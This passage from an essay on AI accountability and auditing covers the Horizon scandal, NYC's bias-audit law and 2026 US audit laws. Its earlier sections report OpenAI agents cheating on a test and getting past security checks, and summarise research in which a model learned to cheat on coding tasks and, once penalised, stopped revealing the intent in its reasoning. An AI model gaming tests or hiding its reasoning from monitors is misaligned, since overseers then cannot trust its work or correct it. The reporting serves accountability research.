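Critics argued that an investigation under these terms was not independent, because the company had chosen the scope, could edit the text and could decide whether to invite the same people again. They also thought the team was too small and objected to using one of the models involved to analyse the evidence. Some called for the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have by law. METR conceded that it had kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, but it stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI for providing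 more data when asked.

The critics' case is strongest on what the report leaves out, since readers cannot check why OpenAI set the limits where it did. It is less convincing about findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as the number of agents in the attack, because the company had no obvious reason to want those published. OpenAI also invited the team back twice and expanded the set of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300 for the third visit. Most of the published analysis is based on the larger set.

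### Written reasoning as evidence

Before the investigation, The Decoder reported that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their tests. The investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrote in their reasoning that the program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by forbidden means. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's program did not do this. No one could have learned from Hugging Face's records of 17,600 actions that the agents were acting on a false assumption about OpenAI's test.

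This conclusion depends on treating what a model writes as evidence of why it acts. Current models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. The advantage of a chain of thought over a later explanation is that it can influence the result, because the model processes the written steps as it produces the rest of its output. But a great deal of what the model computes between one word and the next never appears in the text.

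In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If the hint was followed by a switch to the suggested answer, it had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

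At such rates, silence is weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model relied on an applicant's district. If a model that relies on the district mentions it 25% of the time, and one that does not never mentions it, then the probability that it relied on the district despite not mentioning it is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

so reading the reasoning and finding nothing has lowered the investigator's estimate only from 50% to 43%. A mention, by contrast, would settle the matter under these assumptions. Real models may also give reasons that played no part, so an investigator should still test a reason that the model does mention.

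Written reasoning can nevertheless expose misconduct that is hard to detect from actions alone. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A second model caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the first model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. The researchers then penalised the first model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With a strong penalty, it continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. The value of written reasoning as evidence therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which an outsider may be unable to find out.

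In 2026, the Hugging Face transcripts showed agents writing openly about cheating on the test and getting past automated security checks. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. The agents may have seldom considered it or seldom written it down, and the AI analysts may have missed some cases.

What the agents did write could also be ambiguous. One agent described an alternative method as less suspicious, and an AI analyst argued that the agent had an automated filter in mind, not a person. In other passages, METR could not work out what the agent meant, even with the surrounding text.

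The bank's ombudsman might not get this far. Several companies that sell access to closed models show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so the bank may have only the summary to log. But the ombudsman can test a stated reason against the rest of the record. If the agent wrote that it discarded the third payslip because the scan was unreadable, the ombudsman can check the stored scan. If the scan is blurred, the bank can run the agent 20 times with the blurred scan and 20 times with a clear one. If the agent discards the payslip just as often when the scan is clear, the discard must have had another cause.

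## Whether a traceable record makes anyone accountable

Suppose the bank's logs are complete, and the ombudsman can trace the refusal from the blurred payslip to the loan officer who approved the refusal after 20 seconds. In some areas of law, a forum can hold someone to account without establishing how a decision came about, contrary to the first step of the argument. In other cases, courts punished the wrong people even though the records existed.

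### Liability without a trace

Under strict liability, whoever causes a certain kind of harm has to pay for it, even if they were careful. In English law, for example, the keeper of a tiger that mauls a passer-by is liable however good the fence was, so the court does not have to find out how the tiger escaped.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies a similar rule to software, including learned systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either point once she shows that it is likely. The company then has to disprove the presumed point, so opacity becomes a problem for the company as well as the victim. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not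 a refused loan.

In theory, strict liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants a year and each loses €3,000. If it had to compensate them all, it would pay €300,000, so a repair costing €200,000 would be worthwhile. But a refused applicant often cannot tell that the refusal was wrong. If only ten of them claim compensation, the bank pays €30,000 and saves money by leaving the fault in place. The bank could also pay a claimant without discovering that a branch had recorded its customers' debts wrongly, and the same error would affect the next applicant.

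A forum can also judge a system by its overall results. A regulator could require the bank to keep its refusal rates for men and women within two percentage points of each other, and could check this without tracing any single decision. But the bank could meet this rule and still refuse a woman because of another customer's debts. The results also don't show which refusals were wrong, because the people refused never get the chance to repay.

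Accountability therefore does not always require a traceable record. A forum can award compensation or limit a disparity between groups without one. But it needs a record to tell a particular applicant why the bank refused her, and usually to decide whether someone at the bank was careless or dishonest.

### The Horizon convictions

Horizon was accounting software from Fujitsu that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Programmers had written its rules by hand, so under the argument it counts as readable. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches and had to make up shortfalls from their own money. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought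 itself.

Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and detailed records of activity at each branch. The accused could not see the error log, and many never received the detailed records for their own branch. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a Horizon bug that had affected about 60 branches. The meeting notes included a warning that disclosing the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. That October, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison for 15 months. Her lawyers had asked for information about Horizon's faults, but the Post Office did not tell them about the bug.

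The Post Office's Horizon accounting system recorded a shortfall at a subpostmistress's branch, and the prosecution used that record against her. A false record can help to hold the wrong person to account if only one side can check it.

In 2019, after 555 subpostmasters had sued, the High Court found a material risk that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The error log, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing, was important evidence, but nobody traced most of the shortfalls to a particular bug. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. The judges could condemn this conduct without knowing how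 the software had produced each figure.

### Seeing a system without power over it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that seeing inside a system does not in itself give people power over it. Disclosure works only if someone is able and willing to act on it, and an organisation that nobody can shame or punish can reveal its faults and continue as before. It can also disclose so much that nobody finds the important part, as the bank might by sending an applicant 40,000 pages of logs. Disclosure may leave oversight to individuals who lack the time or training for it. Ananny and Crawford also stressed that a system includes people and institutions, so someone who studies only the code can miss much of what makes it harmful.

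The Post Office Horizon case suggests that public evidence of a system's faults is not enough to hold anyone accountable. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, yet prosecutions continued for years. The High Court's findings were public from December 2019, but Parliament did not quash the hundreds of remaining convictions until May 2024, after a television drama that January had caused an outcry. By mid-2025, nobody from the Post Office or Fujitsu had stood trial over the affair.

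Diakopoulos similarly argues that audits produce information that forums must work to understand and apply, but do not guarantee accountability. However, Ananny and Crawford's argument is conceptual and does not show how often disclosure fails. The people who eventually cleared the subpostmasters also needed evidence about the software.

### Evidence spread across suppliers

In the Horizon cases, the Post Office brought the charges while Fujitsu held much of the evidence. A decision by the bank's lending agent may involve more companies. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that EU law is getting clearer about which organisation has the legal duty, but that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular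 result.

An ombudsman might have to put these questions to several companies:

| Question about the refusal | Who is likely to hold the evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the credit register send the right customer's debts? | The register, and the bank if it kept a copy |
| Who set the rule for discarding unreadable payslips? | The supplier of the loan software |
| Did the language model change between the bank's tests and the refusal? | The model's developer |
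| Did the loan officer read the file before approving the refusal? | The bank |

Each company can blame another and give a true reason. The bank did not build the software, the software supplier did not train the language model, and the model's developer knew nothing about the loan.

Courts can close some of these gaps. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet knew how the assessment worked but declined to explain it fully. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the procedure had used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. In 2023, the same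 court had ruled that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on its score, which places a legal duty on the company that has the evidence.

Such rulings help only if someone kept the evidence. The EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The bank's supplier could use such an agreement to obtain version records from the model's developer. The applicant is not a party to the agreement and would still depend on the bank, a regulator or a court.

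### From algorithmists to auditors

In 2013, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier proposed a new profession, the algorithmist, to give people like her someone to turn to. They modelled it on accountants, who work both inside companies and as outside auditors. Algorithmists would vow to be impartial and keep secrets, and would review the choice of data and model and the interpretation of results. External algorithmists would carry out audits ordered by a court or regulator, take companies as clients, and help people who felt harmed by a prediction appeal against it. Internal ones would check analyses before release and be the first point of contact for complaints. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier hoped that this market of competing experts would prevent more intrusive regulation.

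Today's external auditors do some of the algorithmist's work with fewer rights. An algorithmist would have had access to the algorithms, statistical methods and datasets behind a disputed decision, but Casper and colleagues found that outside auditors of the leading commercial models have had to rely mainly on querying them. Algorithmists would also have faced lawsuits for breaking professional standards, whereas AI auditors do not yet have settled standards. A refused applicant could have gone to an algorithmist as she would to a lawyer, but Diakopoulos notes that outsiders can audit a system before its release only if the company invites them or a law requires it.

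The internal role has a counterpart in the company audit that Raji and colleagues designed. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier admitted that an employee who is impartial about the employer may seem odd, but replied that newspapers such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* employed ombudsmen who often criticised them in public. The *Post* gave up its ombudsman in 2013, the year their book appeared, and the *Times* abolished its equivalent in 2017. Their other example, Germany's in-house data-protection officers, has lasted, probably because the law requires many companies to have one and makes the officer hard to dismiss. Diakopoulos likewise thinks that the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it. He would call a product team's check of its own work an evaluation or assurance exercise rather than an audit.

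### New York City's Local Law 144

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, as the world's first to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for differences by sex and race, and must post a summary.

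The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the tool's selection rate for one group by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. As a rule of thumb, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

These audits judge a tool by its results and need no trace of individual decisions, but they do depend on employers to disclose them. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 of the notices the law also requires. The final version of the study covered 391 employers and found 18 reports, again about 5%.

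The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law covers a tool only if it plays a predominant role in the decision, so an employer whose managers play that role is exempt. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website therefore cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or considers its tool exempt. The study's title refers to this uncertainty.

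Most of the audits that the researchers did find reported ratios that met the 0.8 threshold. They suspected that employers were publishing good results and withholding bad ones. Consumer Reports quotes them as saying that lawyers might even advise a client that breaking the law is less risky than publishing figures a rejected applicant could use in court. If they are right, the duty to publish discourages employers from disclosing bad results, which are the ones that matter most.

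In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DiNapoli's office explained in a newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did not review the bias audits adequately.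 The department has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

The department had the power to act but often did not know which employers to act against, the reverse of the failure that worried Ananny and Crawford.

### Audit laws and pledges in 2026

In 2026, two US states passed laws on AI audits, and the companies that build the most capable models made their own promises. Most of these measures concern AI developers, and few give auditors any right of access.

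| Measure | Status | Legal force | Auditor's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Large developers must have a yearly audit | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Voluntary | No right of access |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; registry due by January 2029 | Auditors must register, but the law obliges no company to hire one | None in the official summary |
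| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Left to each company |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Made in September 2026 | Voluntary | Evaluators embedded in the company |

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes its law, which the governor signed on 6 July, as the first to mandate independent safety audits of the most advanced models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is narrower than that description suggests. It requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including whether it follows its own framework. NYU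 Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes this as companies having to show compliance with their own standards. A developer that promises little would therefore find the audit easier to pass.

The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, though the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe the method, the kind of information reviewed and any significant breach. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a copy and send one to the state's attorney general. It can redact both copies to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

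Under the Illinois Act, only the attorney general can sue a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly also lets a state agency impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file a required disclosure statement or correct false information in it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it offers nothing to someone refused a loan.

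The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's SB 813, calls the law's framework voluntary. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to draw up criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. Developers don't have to hire one, but they have some reason to do so. If someone sues over harm from a system, the court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A draft that the California State Assembly analysed would have created a commission to publish standards for the audits themselves, but the final law has no such commission.

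The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, it will bar anyone not registered with the state from selling or conducting the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the register. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but this rule does not appear in the official summary of the final law.

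President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so it creates no legal duties. In the one-page document, the companies agree to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

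According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditors report to the board committee. This committee, the forum in Bovens' terms, is therefore part of the company that is supposed to answer to it. A board can impose real consequences, such as dismissing an executive, but its members owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. However, according to the same text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

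Two of the signatories had already promised something more specific. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could watch decisions as people make them, instead of reconstructing them from logs after an accident, as METR's team had to do. But both pledges are voluntary, so the companies can withdraw them.

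### Auditors whom the audited company chooses and pays

None of these measures stops the company from choosing its own auditor. Illinois and California also expressly allow the company to pay the auditor, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

Supporters can point to financial audits, which companies have long paid for. Citizen Portal reports that at a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition argued that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. The arrangement also makes the developer pay, and may bring in experts whom a government could not afford. Companies may be more willing to share secrets with people they have chosen, and OpenAI did give METR's team more transcripts when asked. A public body would not necessarily do better, as New York City's weak enforcement showed.

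The main objection is that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result, but a developer hires an auditor every year and can choose a different one after a harsh report. METR faced a similar pressure and admitted keeping in mind that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders.

Financial audits can fail to hold companies accountable. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it, then approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the law relies on the board to check the auditors' work.

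The best evidence on the alternative comes from a pollution-audit experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

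The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting the plants choose their auditors. Still, a state could copy the whole design. California will have a register of auditors to draw from, and Illinois will charge large developers a yearly fee that could be extended to pay the auditors.

The repeated measurements would be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, a second inspector could go to the same chimney, take another reading and compare it with a legal limit. Rechecking an AI audit this way would require an agreed test and an agreed limit. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature because the field lacks objective standards. The Chamber speaks for companies that would face the audits, but it is right that without such standards two auditors could disagree and neither could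 be shown to be wrong.
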